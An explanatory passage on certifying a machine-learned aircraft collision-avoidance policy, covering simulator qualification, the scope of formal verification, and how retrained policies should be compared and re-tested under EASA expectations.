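The log also helps a reviewer judge how much the engineers relied on the simulator. EASA suggests that organisations should qualify an AI-based tool unless they fully and independently verify its output. By the same reasoning, the optimiser that proposes penalties may need little scrutiny, since later tests will show whether the resulting policy is good. The simulator that runs those tests needs much more. If engineers also used it to train the policy, and it wrongly assumes that every pilot responds after exactly five seconds, the policy may look excellent because training and testing share that error.

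### Proofs and limits

To check the frozen policy, the applicant would run a verifier on the exact network that will fly. The most useful properties to check would be limits on how early and how late an alert may come, written by people who did not tune the reward.

If the verifier can't handle the whole network, the applicant should list the regions left without a proof and say which tests or run-time limits cover them. A general statement that the network "has been formally verified" would hide how narrow the verified properties were.

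### Retraining

An applicant will eventually want to change a penalty, add a type of intruder or fix a fault. When the flight hardware or software platform changes, EASA already expects an impact analysis to determine which objectives need new evidence. A retrained policy would nearly always need new proofs and performance tests, but evidence about the requirements, the simulator and the hardware could often carry over.

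Two policies with the same overall NMAC rate can fail in different encounters. Suppose the old and new policies each have 120 NMACs in the same 100,000 encounters, but only 40 of these occur in encounters where both policies fail. The new policy then fails in 80 encounters that the old one handled. An operator who has flown the old version for years may reasonably object, even though the risk ratio is unchanged. The applicant should therefore agree with the authority in advance on how many new failures are acceptable and which kinds are not, then run both versions on the same encounters and examine the new failures.

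The rules should also specify what happens if the retrained policy fails. If engineers keep retraining with new seeds until a policy passes, each attempt on the same encounters adds to K. A sensible rule would require a fresh set of encounters for each new candidate and a report on every attempt, including the failures.
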